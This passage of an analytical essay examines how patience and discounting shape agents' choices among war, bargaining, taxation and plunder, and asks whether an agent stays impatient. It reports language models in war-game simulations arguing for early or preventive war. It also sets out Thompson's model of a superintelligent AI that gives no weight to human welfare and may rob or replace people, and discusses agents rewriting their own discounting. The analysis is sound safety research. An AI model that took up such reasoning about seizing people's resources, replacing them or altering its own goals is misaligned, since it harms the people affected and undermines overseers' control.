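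Language models can also follow the argument for preventive war. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports that in every simulated nuclear crisis about a shift in power, models argued for acting before the shift happened. But one of them had been told outright in the scenario that its opportunity might not return, so the result does not show that models would arrive at this argument unprompted.

Rivals may fight early even when they know when the game will end, because if victory brings lasting benefits, an early victory is worth more than a late one. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), language models played a war game that they knew would last ten periods. Of 80 games, 60 ended in war in the first period and only one in the last. The paper attributes the early wars to the known deadline, but the value of an early victory might also explain them, and the timing of the wars fits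 both explanations.

### Holding out for better terms

Patience can also delay an agreement that both sides want. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, considers two states that must choose an agreement before they can cooperate. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which patience makes more agreements enforceable, including unequal ones. But patience also gives each state more reason to hold out for favourable terms.

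In one of Fearon's examples, two states prefer different agreements, and each would gain 1 unit a year more from its own choice than from the other's. While they disagree, each loses 5 units a year compared with accepting the other's choice. With a discount rate ρ of 10 per cent, the preferred agreement is worth an extra 10 units today. A state is willing to wait if the other gives in at a rate of at least 50 per cent a year. In the slowest equilibrium, both states give in at exactly that rate, so they take one year on average to agree.

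If ρ falls to 1 per cent, the preferred agreement is worth an extra 100 units. Each state then gives in at a rate of 5 per cent a year, and the average wait is ten years. Two total maximisers could wait forever if the agreement would last forever. The delay is shorter if the agreement's benefits will end soon, because better terms are then worth less.

The result depends partly on the assumption that only two agreements are possible. If the states can propose any compromise and know each other's preferences, they usually agree at once, as in Rubinstein's model. If each is unsure how much the other needs an agreement, in theory they may settle quickly or only after a long delay. A state that needs an agreement less may hold out to show this, and the more patient both states are, the longer it must hold out to be convincing.

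Studies of international negotiations give some support to Fearon's view that disagreement over terms is often a bigger obstacle than fear of cheating. He cites research on the 1978 economic summit in Bonn that found little sign that fear of cheating delayed the talks. But he warns that such evidence is biased, because states seldom negotiate seriously over agreements they don't expect to be enforceable. Political leaders' patience is also hard to measure, so the historical record provides no direct test of whether patience causes the delays.

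### Learning agents that can remove a rival

In an early test, more patient artificial agents were more aggressive. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained pairs of agents by trial and error in two simple video games. In one, Gathering, the agents collect apples, which grow back after a while. An agent can also fire a beam at its rival, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a fixed time. Firing earns no reward, but it lets an agent collect apples undisturbed while its rival is away.

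Agents with a higher δ fired more often. Leibo and colleagues suggest this is because the benefit of removing a rival comes later. Suppose two agents share the apples equally, and one can give up its share for 5 steps to remove the other for the next 25, during which it takes all the apples. This is worthwhile only if δ is above about 0.87. When apples were very plentiful, even patient agents did not learn to attack, because neither could collect apples as fast as they grew back.

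Patience also reduced cooperation in Wolfpack, where two agents hunt a prey and earn more if both are nearby when one catches it. Agents with a higher δ hunted alone more often. The explanation for Gathering doesn't apply, because a wolf can't remove its partner, and Leibo and colleagues give no other. Perhaps hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone, and a δ close to 1 makes learning harder still. But that wouldn't explain the result in Gathering, where attacking is the harder skill.

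The agents in both games also could do little to sustain cooperation through threats. They chose actions based on what they could currently see and did not remember how a rival had behaved earlier. Each treated the other as part of its environment and did not reason about how the other would respond.

Later studies found the opposite effect in games where agents could respond to past behaviour but not remove each other. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed agents that give up some utility to give a partner more. In one version, where each agent sees what both did in the previous round, agents can learn a stable rule of repeating an action after a good result and changing it after a bad one. If an agent gives up 1 unit to give its partner 5, the rule is stable when δ is above 0.25. *Emergence of cooperation* (2026) also reports that agents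 with reputations cooperated much more as δ rose.

None of these studies repeats the Gathering experiment, and no later test seems to vary δ in the same game, so it is uncertain how far the 2017 result depends on the learning method. The 2017 paper's explanation for Gathering agrees with the theory of conflict, since in both cases an agent accepts a loss now to face less competition later.

### What makes patience favour peace

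Patience makes fighting more attractive only if victory improves the winner's future. Suppose arms cost each side 5 per period instead of 30, while a war still destroys 30. If victory is permanent, war is better than armed peace when the discount factor δ is above 0.75. If the loser recovers its full strength after three periods, the two sides together save at most 30 on arms, which is no more than the war destroys, so even an agent that maximises total utility gains nothing by fighting.

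Lasting damage to both sides has the reverse effect. In another game that Geng and colleagues analysed, any refusal to cooperate reduces the benefits of cooperation in the next round, and mutual cooperation restores them. If cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 5 after a round of mutual cooperation, but by only 2 after a refusal, agents can learn to cooperate in both cases when δ is above one third. A patient agent cooperates here because refusing would also reduce its own later benefits.

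The loser's ability to retaliate also matters. If the winner must spend 60 per period to control a defeated rival, war saves nothing on arms. If the loser keeps most of its strength, the threat of later punishment can support cooperation, as in the prisoner's dilemma. A rival too weak to do any damage is protected neither by the cost of controlling it nor by the threat of punishment.

The First World War may illustrate how a long future can encourage both cooperation and fighting. According to Tingley, the political scientist Robert Axelrod argued that soldiers in opposing trenches cooperated because they faced each other for a long time. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that the governments kept fighting partly because each hoped for dominance well into the future. A local attack seldom removed the unit opposite, which could fire back the next day, whereas winning the war promised a lasting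 advantage. This explanation is plausible, but others would also fit.

Reliable disarmament can make peace attractive to patient rivals, because it removes the recurring cost that makes them want to fight. With a prize of 100 and a loss of 30 from war, the crossover depends on the cost of arms as follows:

| Arms per side in each period | War is better when δ is above |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.75 |
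| 1 | 0.94 |
| none | never |

Partial disarmament therefore keeps moderately patient rivals at peace, but a total maximiser with an endless future would still choose war, because even 1 unit of arms per period eventually adds up to more than the war would destroy.

Each side may also be tempted to cheat on a disarmament agreement. If both disarm, each gets 50 per period. Suppose that one side could secretly spend 30 on arms and be certain to win. It would get 40 in that period and 100 in every later one, so cheating would be worthwhile if δ were above one sixth. With only a 60 per cent chance of winning, cheating would be worthwhile if δ were above about 0.79. In both cases, patience makes the agreement less secure, because the victim cannot punish the cheater after losing.

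But if the other side detects cheating early enough to rearm and have an even chance of winning, the cheater gets 5 on average in the first period and 50 in each later one. Keeping the agreement gives it 50 in every period, so it has no reason to cheat at any δ. Inspections can therefore matter more than how much either side values the future. McBride and Skaperdas expect patience to help, because patient rivals have more reason to pay for courts and other institutions that enforce long-term agreements.

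## How weaker parties and future people are treated

People who cannot fight back, leave or refuse to deal cannot threaten a stronger agent, so how it treats them depends on what it can gain from them and whether it cares about their welfare. Future people are weaker still, because they cannot reward or punish anyone alive today.

### Roving bandits and settled rulers

Suppose first that the strong agent values others only for what it can take from them. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson 1993) discusses China in the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of the country, taxed people heavily and kept much of the money. Even so, most people under one warlord, Feng Yu-hsiang, apparently preferred him to the roving bandits he suppressed.

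Olson argues that a roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, since he will soon move on. People who expect to lose everything produce very little. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves away can collect again next year, so he takes only part of what people produce, which leaves them a reason to keep producing. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

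For example, a ruler might be able to seize everything its subjects own, worth 100, after which they produce nothing. Or it could take 10 in every period forever, starting now. To a ruler with discount factor δ, the second option is worth

10/(1−δ)

which is at least 100 when δ is 0.9 or more. A ruler with δ = 0.8 values the yearly 10 at only 50 and seizes everything, while one with δ = 0.95 values it at 200 and taxes. A total maximiser has collected as much by taxing after ten periods and is ahead from the eleventh, so it taxes unless it expects to lose power before then. The owner of a fishery faces the same choice between emptying the sea and living off the yearly growth.

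A patient ruler may still plunder if its hold on power is weak. With δ = 0.99 and a 12 per cent chance of overthrow each period, its effective discount factor is 0.87, so it seizes the 100. Olson points out that a ruler who expects to last only a year gains by confiscating any asset worth more than a year's tax on it, and by refusing to repay loans. He suggests that subjects therefore had good reason to mean it when they said "long live the king". Their interest in a ruler who expects to last may also explain why so many societies accepted hereditary rule, although a king's son is seldom the ablest candidate.

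Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski, in *Political Economy of Ramsey Taxation*, compare the patience of a self-interested politician with that of the citizens. If the politician is at least as patient, taxes on capital eventually fall to zero. If the politician is less patient, even the best equilibrium for the citizens includes lasting taxes on capital. The zero-tax result comes from earlier work by Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd, but Straub and Werning (2019), in *Positive Long Run Capital Taxation*, showed that it does not follow from their models. A patient politician would therefore not necessarily stop taxing capital, though an impatient one may still tax it more heavily.

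### How much a settled ruler takes

McGuire and Olson (1998), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, turned the argument into a model. A ruler spends G on public goods, such as keeping order, and this raises the income Y(G) that its subjects could produce. A tax rate t discourages work, so they produce only a fraction r(t) of that income. The ruler chooses t and G to maximise what is left after its spending:

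t · r(t) · Y(G) − G

Suppose r(t) is 1 − t and Y(G) is 40 times the square root of G. The ruler sets the tax rate that raises the most revenue, which is 50 per cent. Subjects produce 100 and keep 50, and the ruler spends 25 on order and keeps the other 25. If the subjects governed themselves and taxed only to pay for order, they would set a rate of 25 per cent, spend 56 and keep 169. Without any order, they would produce nothing. Subjects are therefore much better off under a settled ruler than under anarchy, but the ruler taxes them at twice the rate they would choose and spends less than half as much on order.

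The ruler stops spending early because it receives only part of the benefit. At a tax rate of one half, it spends another unit only if this raises its subjects' income by at least two units. Olson calls the ruler's share in the prosperity of its territory an encompassing interest. Members of a governing majority also earn income, so the majority has a larger encompassing interest and takes less from everyone else than a sole ruler would.

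The model covers a single period, and Skaperdas (2011) points out in *Proprietary Public Finance* that it contains no formal argument about how far ahead the ruler looks. Patience determines whether the ruler settles down, but it doesn't lower the tax rate that brings in the most revenue.

Skaperdas also shows that subjects may gain nothing from a settled ruler. In his model of anarchy, people spend half their time guarding what they produce in the other half, and bandits take half of that. Each producer ends up with a quarter of what a full-time producer could make. When a single ruler hires guards and drives out the bandits, total output rises by 60 per cent, but the ruler takes the whole increase. If the ruler is also better than bandits at finding and taking what people produce, each subject ends up with about 15 per cent of a full-time producer's output, less than under anarchy.

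Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that the argument assumes a settled ruler maximises profit, and that Stalin and Mao did not. Olson himself thought that autocrats did most of their harm to society through their appetite for military power, prestige and territory. A ruler with a long horizon has reason to keep its subjects productive, but may use what they produce for wars or purges that harm them.

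### A reputation for keeping promises

A ruler that wants people to produce more has to convince them that they will keep their share. Olson thinks an absolute ruler can never fully convince them, because no court can hold it to its promises and its successor may be less patient. A record of fair treatment can partly replace a court. In 1989, the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine analysed a patient player that faces a series of partners, each of whom deals with it only once but can see how it treated the earlier ones.

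Suppose a new group of subjects arrives in each period. They can produce 10 at no cost or 100 at a cost of 30, and they must choose before they know whether the ruler will take half or everything. Producing 100 is better for them if they think the ruler is more than two-thirds likely to take only half. In any single period, the ruler gets more by taking everything. The subjects know this, so they produce 10, although both sides would be better off if they produced 100 and the ruler took half.

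Now suppose the subjects think there is a 1 per cent chance that the ruler always takes half on principle. An ordinary ruler can imitate a principled one by taking half. Whenever the subjects produce only 10, they must think the chance that the ruler will take half is at most two in three. If the ruler then takes half, Bayes's rule implies that the probability they give to a principled ruler rises by a factor of at least 1.5. Because that probability starts at 1 per cent, this can happen at most 11 times before they are confident enough to produce 100 in every later period.

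If the ruler always takes half, it therefore gets 5 in at most 11 periods and 50 in all the others. The table shows the average income it can be sure of, with each period weighted by the ruler's own discount factor.

| δ | Income per period the ruler can be sure of | How |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | by taking everything |
| 0.9 | 19 | by always taking half |
| 0.99 | 45 | by always taking half |
| 0.999 | 49.5 | by always taking half |
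| 1 (total maximiser, endless future) | 50 | by always taking half |

In an ordinary repeated game, patience only makes cooperation possible. In this game, it also guarantees the ruler a good income in every equilibrium, as long as there is some small chance that the ruler is principled. But the subjects must be able to see how the ruler treated others. If they are so frightened that they produce nothing, the ruler has no opportunity to show restraint.

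A patient ruler may also prefer a reputation for cruelty. Suppose a ruler loses 40 units of utility by crushing a revolt and 10 by giving in, but each concession encourages another revolt in the next period. If crushing the first revolt ends all revolts, the ruler avoids losing 10 in every later period, so crushing it is worthwhile if the discount factor δ is at least 0.75. A less patient ruler gives in each time.

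### When patience makes a ruler harsher

A patient ruler wants to keep its position for a long time, which gives it a reason to keep its subjects weak. Suppose a ruler collects 10 per period and faces a 1 per cent chance of overthrow in each period. By closing schools and restricting travel, it could halve that chance, but its income would fall to 8 because its subjects would produce less. These restrictions raise its expected total income from 1,000 to 1,600, so a total maximiser imposes them. A ruler with a discount factor of δ = 0.9 leaves its subjects alone, because the restrictions lower its expected discounted income from 92 to 77. The restrictions benefit the ruler only if δ is above about 0.985.

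Patience also increases the value of replacing people with something more productive. Suppose the ruler who can seize 100 or collect 10 per period has a third option, which is to seize the 100, spend 200 on machines that use the subjects' land, and earn 12 in every later period.

| δ | Seize everything | Tax the subjects | Seize and replace them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100 | 50 | −52 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 200 | 128 |
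| 0.99 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,088 |

The ruler taxes its subjects only if its discount factor δ is between 0.9 and about 0.982. At a lower δ it robs them for the immediate gain, and at a higher δ it robs them because it can wait for the machines to repay their cost. A total maximiser with an endless future replaces them with the machines, while one with a deadline between about 10 and 56 periods away would tax them. Olson's argument doesn't cover this case, because Olson assumes that people remain the ruler's best source of income.

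### Superintelligent AI as a settled ruler

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, applies Olson's argument to an AI system that is far more capable than any person and gives no weight to human welfare. In his example, the system makes paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. He begins with a case where governments can punish theft, then considers cases where people are in progressively worse positions.

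| People's position | What restrains the AI | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| They can punish theft | fear of punishment | punishing costs people less than the theft would |
| They can't punish, but can move to a rival AI | loss of later income | δ(S − s) ≥ S − T |
| They can neither punish nor leave | loss of later income | δ(S − s) ≥ S − T |
| The AI has only one chance to take from them | people produce little unless it pays in advance | δ ≥ I/E |

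In the second and third rows, S is what the AI gets by taking everything, T is what it gets per period by taking a moderate share, and s is what it gets per period after taking everything. With S = 100, T = 10 and s = 0, the condition gives a crossover at δ = 0.9. If the AI could still get 5 per period after robbing people, the crossover would rise to about 0.947.

The last row draws on work by the economist Peter Leeson about bandits in precolonial west central Africa. If people expect the AI to steal whatever they produce, they produce only enough for themselves. The AI then has to pay first and wait for the goods. Trade is worth E to the AI and ignoring people is worth I, so trading is worthwhile if the delay doesn't reduce its value below I. If I is 8 and E is 10, the AI needs a δ of at least 0.8. The argument assumes that the AI cannot force people to work, or take their mines and produce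 the zinc itself.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only when the AI is impatient and people can neither punish it nor leave. He expects a superintelligent AI to be patient, because a digital system can restore itself from a backup and has no natural lifespan. But a long life only makes more future utility available, and an agent can still discount that utility heavily. A total maximiser that expects a rival to replace it soon would also have a short effective horizon.

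The assumption that T is larger than s is a more serious difficulty. It means that people who keep producing are worth more to the AI than whatever it could do after robbing them. Thompson defends the assumption with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. The AI could leave zinc production to people and use its own time for harder work.

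But the argument from comparative advantage depends on people keeping the land, energy and materials they live on. An AI that can take these also has to consider whether it could put them to better use. If it could earn 12 per period from them without first paying for machines, s would be 12 and the condition would require a δ above 1, so even a total maximiser would take everything. Thompson's result is therefore most convincing for a period when AI systems are powerful but still depend on human work.

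The protection is also modest. Thompson accepts that the model covers slavery, where a patient owner would provide food, education and medical care only as far as they increased output. Rivalry between AI systems may not help much either. In Thompson's model, rivalry protects people because they can move to a system that takes less, but in Skaperdas's model of competing rulers, people can't choose whom to live under, and the rulers spend the gains from better order on fighting one another.

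### Discounting other people's welfare

An agent whose utility includes other people's welfare has a reason to treat them well even if they produce nothing for it. But if it discounts at 1 per cent a year, it gives welfare a century from now a weight of 0.37. Welfare in 500 years gets a weight of 0.007, so about 145 people living 500 years from now would count as much as one person today.

Small differences in the discount rate matter for climate policy because most of its benefits come late. The economist William Nordhaus used a rate of 1.5 per cent, which gives welfare a century away a weight of 0.23. Nicholas Stern's rate of 0.1 per cent, which he included only to allow for the risk of extinction, gives the same welfare a weight of 0.90. In *'The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿'?*, the philosopher Mogensen attributes their disagreement about how fast to cut emissions mainly to discounting.

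Most moral philosophers agree with Ramsey that discounting later people's welfare is indefensible. In *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit argued that an injury doesn't matter less for each year before it happens, just as it doesn't matter less for each mile between the victim and the person who caused it. They accepted that later effects are often less certain or fall on richer people, but thought an agent should account for uncertainty and wealth directly, since neither changes at a fixed rate per year. Simon Caney, whom Mogensen quotes, argues that when a person lives is not the kind of feature that could affect what they are entitled to.

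The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against discounting with extreme examples in a 2008 post on the blog Overcoming Bias. An agent that gives welfare 5 per cent less weight for each year of delay would save one person from torture today even if 168 people were tortured a century later as a result. The same agent should be willing to burn more than 1.2 billion people today if that could have saved the philosopher Giordano Bruno from the stake in 1600.

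A discounting agent could avoid the second example by giving the past no extra weight. But if it had been alive in 1600 with the same δ, it would have preferred to save Bruno on the same terms. Since an exponential discounter is time-consistent, it would have to say that its earlier plan was wrong. The first example doesn't depend on giving the past extra weight, so a discounting agent can only accept it or lower its rate until the numbers seem less shocking.

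Discounting is easier to defend within one life than across generations. Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible* (2019) argues that if the aim is to satisfy people's preferences, a person's preference for having good things early counts like any other. This argument doesn't extend to later generations, because the person who prefers the earlier benefit is not the person who would lose the later one.

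Present people's wishes can partly protect future people. Yudkowsky warned that an AI with a planning horizon of a thousand years would be willing to make the galaxy explode one year after that horizon. A commenter replied that an AI trying to give people the world they desire would avoid this, because people don't want to live in a galaxy that is about to explode. This protection lasts only as long as people care what happens after the horizon, and it covers only the disasters they know about.

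### What a total maximiser could ask of people now

If later people count equally, their number can make almost any sacrifice by the present generation seem worthwhile. Kenneth Arrow, drawing on work by Koopmans, imagined an investment that only the present generation can make and that gives every later generation a small benefit. A total maximiser with an endless future accepts any finite loss for a permanent gain, so it would ask the present generation to give up nearly everything it has. Arrow thought it reasonable in itself to treat generations equally, but he also thought this conflicted with a strong intuition that nobody may demand so much of any one generation.

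Less extreme cases also lead to large sacrifices. If an agent lives off wealth that earns a constant return r, the Ramsey rule implies that it saves a share (r − ρ)/(ηr) of its income. The table shows this share for r = 5 per cent and η = 1.5, along with the weight each discount rate gives to later people's welfare.

| ρ | Share of income saved | Weight after 100 years | Weight after 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
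| 0 (total maximiser) | 67% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 65% | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 1% | 53% | 0.37 | 0.007 |
| 1.5% | 47% | 0.23 | 0.0006 |
| 3.5% | 20% | 0.03 | 0.00000003 |

A discount rate high enough to bring saving down to a fifth of income also gives almost no weight to the utility of people who live in 500 years. The total maximiser would save less if it gave more weight to the fact that later generations will be richer. With η = 4, it would save a quarter of its income without any discounting. But this does not help in Arrow's example, where the total is infinite, or when later generations will be poorer.

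Mintz-Woo thinks that without discounting, everyone alive would be "slaves to the future", obliged to put the survival of humanity before any care for one another. The philosopher Christian Tarsney takes the opposite view, arguing that helping the world's poorest people is also demanding, and nobody takes this as a reason to value distant people less. Mintz-Woo answers that the rich could end extreme poverty at a small cost if they acted together, whereas the claims of everyone who might ever live have no comparable limit.

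He proposes to ease this burden with a low discount rate, based on the chance that a policy will make no difference. But a rate of 0.1 per cent reduces saving only from 67 to 65 per cent of income, so on these figures most of the burden remains.

Parfit's answer was to limit the sacrifice directly. One can hold that nobody has to give up more than a certain amount for others, without claiming that later welfare matters less. The two views lead to different choices when preventing a harm requires little sacrifice. Suppose that careless storage of some poison will kill a million people in 500 years. At a rate of 3.5 per cent, those deaths count for about a thirtieth of one death today, so a discounting agent would spend very little to prevent them. A limit on sacrifice would not justify neglecting them, because safe storage might cost almost nothing.

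The legal scholar Douglas Kysar rejects the demandingness argument for a different reason. He argues that its absurd results follow only if society has already decided to maximise total welfare, and whether it should is part of the dispute. People can therefore reject both discounting and extreme saving, but a total maximiser by definition has to maximise the sum. It could respect a limit on sacrifice only if something outside the sum imposed that limit.

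Equal concern for different times can also affect how an agent treats people of different ages. In *Should We Take Everything from the Old to Give to the Young?*, Decker describes an argument by the economist Maya Eden that assumes a market interest rate of 6 per cent and a social discount rate of 1.5 per cent. A 20-year-old who can save at 6 per cent values a dollar at age 70 at about 5 cents now. A society that discounts at 1.5 per cent values a dollar for a 70-year-old in fifty years the same as 47 cents for a 70-year-old today. It therefore values 5 cents for a 20-year-old today as much as 47 cents for a 70-year-old today, and would take a dollar from someone aged 70 to give a little over 11 cents to someone aged 20.

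The argument relies on accepting people's own trade-offs between youth and age. A total maximiser that gives equal weight to welfare at every age need not accept them, but it can avoid this conclusion only by overruling people's judgements about their own lives.

Discounting can make an agent more generous to people who are suffering now. Sung's *Time Bias and Altruism* argues that we ought to give up some of our own well-being in the distant future to relieve the current suffering of others, and so questions saving for old age while others starve. Suppose a gift would relieve 30 units of suffering today but reduce the giver's welfare by 100 units in thirty years. An agent that counts everyone's welfare equally but applies an annual discount factor of δ = 0.95 values the later loss at about 21 units and makes the gift. A total maximiser keeps the money, because 100 is more than 30.

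### Caring more for one's own descendants

Most people think it right to care more about their own children than about strangers. Several economists have suggested that this could justify discounting, and Stern called it the only ethical argument for a positive rate that has "some traction". Mogensen examines a version he calls discounting for kinship. In this version, people may give special weight to their children, somewhat less to their grandchildren, and less again to each later generation. The weight depends on kinship rather than time, but more distant relatives usually live later.

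This avoids Caney's objection. Mogensen cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but he does not think other people have lower moral status, and he does not expect everyone else to put her first. Someone can likewise care less about remote descendants without believing that they have lower moral status.

One of Parfit's two objections was that special relationships do not permit anyone to inflict grave harm on strangers, so they cannot justify discounting such harms. Mogensen replies that relationships do affect the ethics of harm. Many people think it permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but the reasons against doing so are much stronger if that one person is your own child. He adds that large policies change who will be born. A few centuries later, there may be nobody alive who would also have existed under a different policy, so it is hard to say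 that the policy harmed anyone.

Parfit's other objection was that weakening family ties would not give a constant discount rate. If concern halved with each generation of 25 years, the rate would be constant at about 2.8 per cent a year. But concern might fall quickly between children and great-grandchildren and hardly at all after that, so the rate would decline over time. Mogensen argues that neither of Parfit's objections defeats the idea.

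A greater difficulty, he thinks, is that family ties connect a person to only some of those who will live. A stranger born in 500 years is no more of a stranger than one alive today, so kinship gives no reason to favour the living stranger. Another problem is that when everyone's family ties are added up, total concern may not fall from one generation to the next. If each couple has two children, the number of a person's descendants doubles each generation, at least until family lines start to overlap, and this offsets a halving of concern for each descendant.

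Mogensen's solution treats some decisions as belonging to humanity as a whole. In climate policy, everyone alive arguably shares a special relationship with the next generation and a weaker one with those that follow. He thinks this removes most of the limits on kinship-based discounting. The solution depends on whether humanity can, as a group, have reasons of its own in addition to those of its members. Even if it can, the argument supports discounting only by agents that have special relationships of this kind.

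### Deals across time

In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, the economist Robin Hanson replied that people do not care much about their ancestors either. Someone who died centuries ago may have wanted to be remembered and revered, and people today could still satisfy that wish, but they seldom do. Hanson therefore sees a conflict between generations over how to use resources. He suggests that they make deals in which people today invest for the future and future people honour them in return.

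Present and future people could both gain from a trade. At a return of 5 per cent, 1 unit invested today grows to about 130 in a century. Someone too impatient to invest for the sake of later people might do so in exchange for being remembered.

An agreement between generations is hard to enforce because the later generation benefits first and pays when the investors are dead. It has a reason to pay if it expects its successors to honour its wishes only if it has honoured those of its predecessors. Each generation then protects its reputation, much as a ruler does when dealing with a series of short-lived partners. Law can also help. Olson notes that people in stable democracies set up trusts for their great-grandchildren and foundations that they expect to last indefinitely, because they trust later courts to respect their wishes.

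Future people cannot bargain, because they can't refuse an unfair offer or stop the present generation from using up what they will need. The present generation is likely to make a deal only with those future people whose remembrance or gratitude it wants.

### Whether others count, and when they live

Giving even a little weight to other people's welfare can change how patience affects an agent's behaviour. The ruler in the earlier example can seize 100, collect 10 per period, or seize the 100 and replace its subjects with machines. Here, the subjects together have 20 units of welfare per period if the ruler taxes them, and none if it robs or replaces them. The table shows how the ruler's choice depends on the weight it gives their welfare relative to its own income.

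| Weight on the subjects' welfare | Seizes everything if δ is below | Replaces them if δ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.982 |
| 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.991 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | never |
| 1 | 0.70 | never |

If the ruler gives its subjects' welfare a weight of 0.1 or more, it never replaces them, and greater patience can only improve how it treats them. If it gives their welfare no weight, patience protects them only while they remain its best source of income. So whether the ruler gives their welfare any weight matters more than its exact discount factor.

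A ruler that discounts future utility may rob people even if it values their welfare equally with its own, because most of their loss comes later. Discounting also affects people not yet born. With δ = 0.99 per year, an agent that counts everyone's welfare would give one person 1 unit today even if this cost 100 people 1 unit each in 500 years, because it values their combined loss at only 0.66 units. A total maximiser with the same concern for everyone would refuse, because it values that loss at the full 100 units.

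## Whether an impatient agent stays impatient

An agent's patience can change in several ways. The agent may revise its plans as time passes or alter itself. More patient agents may take over its resources, and its developers may retrain it.

### When an agent keeps to its plan

An agent that makes a plan today gives a weight to utility at each future date. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, work out when it will still want to follow that plan later. Let d(k, t) be the weight that the agent, at step k, gives to utility at step t. The agent is time-consistent in every environment only if, for each k, there is a positive constant α_k such that

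d(k, t) = α_k · d(1, t) for every t from k onwards

Multiplying all the weights by the same constant doesn't change any choice, so the condition means that the agent must never change how it trades off utility at one future date against utility at another.

If the weight on future utility depends only on the delay, exponential discounting is the only time-consistent rule, as Robert Strotz showed in 1955. As time passes, a delay of ten steps becomes nine, then eight. For the agent to be time-consistent, the ratio between the weights at neighbouring delays must therefore be the same at every delay, which gives the weights δ, δ², δ³ and so on. Equal weighting is the case δ = 1.

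Small departures from the condition do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the loss from changing plans is limited by how much the weights shift from step to step, so an agent that rounds δ slightly differently at each step still does almost as well as it planned.

### Why an exponential discounter would not make itself more patient

An exponential discounter judges any change to itself by its present discount factor, δ. An agent with δ = 0.9 that can have 10 units now or 30 in twenty steps values the later option at 3.6, so it would take the 10. If it raised its δ to 0.99, it would wait for the 30. By its present δ that is a loss of 6.4, so it would give up as much as 6.4 units now to avoid becoming more patient. A total maximiser prefers the 30, so it would give up as much as 20 units to avoid becoming impatient enough to take the 10.

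Other agents can give an impatient agent a reason to become more patient. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent with a discount factor of δ = 0.4 is too impatient to cooperate, so it can expect mutual defection, worth 1.67. If it could visibly raise its δ above 0.5 and its partner then cooperated, it would get 5, still valued at δ = 0.4. It might also make itself more patient to get a larger share in bargaining.

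### How a hyperbolic discounter changes its mind

A hyperbolic discounter can reverse its preference simply because a reward has come closer. For example, an agent might weight a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t) and have a choice between 10 units and waiting one more step for 15. It values the two options as follows.

| Steps until the 10 is available | Value of the 10 | Value of the 15 | Preference |
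|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.25 | wait for 15 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3 | wait for 15 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | indifferent |
| 0 | 10 | 7.5 | take 10 |

The extra step of waiting for the 15 barely reduces its weight relative to the 10 when both rewards are far away, but it halves the 15's weight when the 10 is available at once. An exponential discounter prefers the 15 at every distance if its δ is above two thirds, and the 10 at every distance if its δ is below that.

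A hyperbolic discounter that foresees the reversal would give up some utility to bind its later self. It would give up as much as 0.34 units ten steps ahead to make sure it waits, and as much as 0.5 three steps ahead. Once the reward of 10 is available, it would give up as much as 2.5 to undo the arrangement, so the binding has to be hard to escape. Lattimore and Hutter mention a recovering alcoholic who pours the drink away in the morning, knowing they will be tempted in the evening.

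*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) distinguishes three ways such an agent might behave. In its example, the agent can pay 1 unit for a gym membership, lose 16 by exercising, and then gain 30 from being fit. With the same weights, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start. After the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so it would rather go home.

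| Type of agent | What it does | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute: keeps to its first plan | buys the membership and exercises | 1 |
| Naive: expects to keep to its plan but doesn't | buys the membership and goes home | −1 |
| Sophisticated: predicts its later choice | never buys the membership | 0 |

The sophisticated agent predicts its own behaviour and so avoids wasting its money, but it still doesn't exercise. It would give up to 1 unit for a reliable way to commit itself to exercising.

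Lattimore and Hutter treat an agent's later selves as separate players in a game. They consider an agent that can collect a single reward of 1/2 now, 2/3 at the next step, 3/4 at the one after, and so on, but that considers only the current step and the next. With this moving horizon, a naive agent never collects. A sophisticated agent waits if it expects its next self to collect, and otherwise collects at once. This gives two stable patterns, in which the selves would collect either at odd steps or at even steps. The first self prefers even steps, which yield 2/3 instead of 1/2, but the theory does not guarantee that all the selves will settle on the same pattern. Lattimore and Hutter see this as another reason to give agents time-consistent weights.

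### What an artificial agent could do about it

An artificial agent that discounts hyperbolically can't rely on its later self to carry out a long plan. It has reason to treat that self somewhat like another agent with different goals, for example by limiting the later self's options or resources. If it can rewrite its own code, it can remove the conflict between its present and later goals altogether.

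A hyperbolic discounter that could rewrite itself to be time-consistent would do better to attach today's weights permanently to calendar dates than to adopt a constant δ, which would change how it now trades off future dates. Utility t steps after the rewrite would then always have a weight of 1/(1 + t). These weights satisfy Lattimore and Hutter's condition for time consistency and make the agent more patient over time. On the day of the rewrite, it gives utility one step ahead half the weight of present utility. A hundred steps later, it gives utility one step ahead 99 per cent of the weight of present utility.

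A hyperbolic discounter that can rewrite itself therefore has a reason to make itself grow more patient over time. An exponential discounter has no such reason, so it would be a better choice for a designer who relies on impatience to keep an agent safe.

### Growing more patient without changing plans

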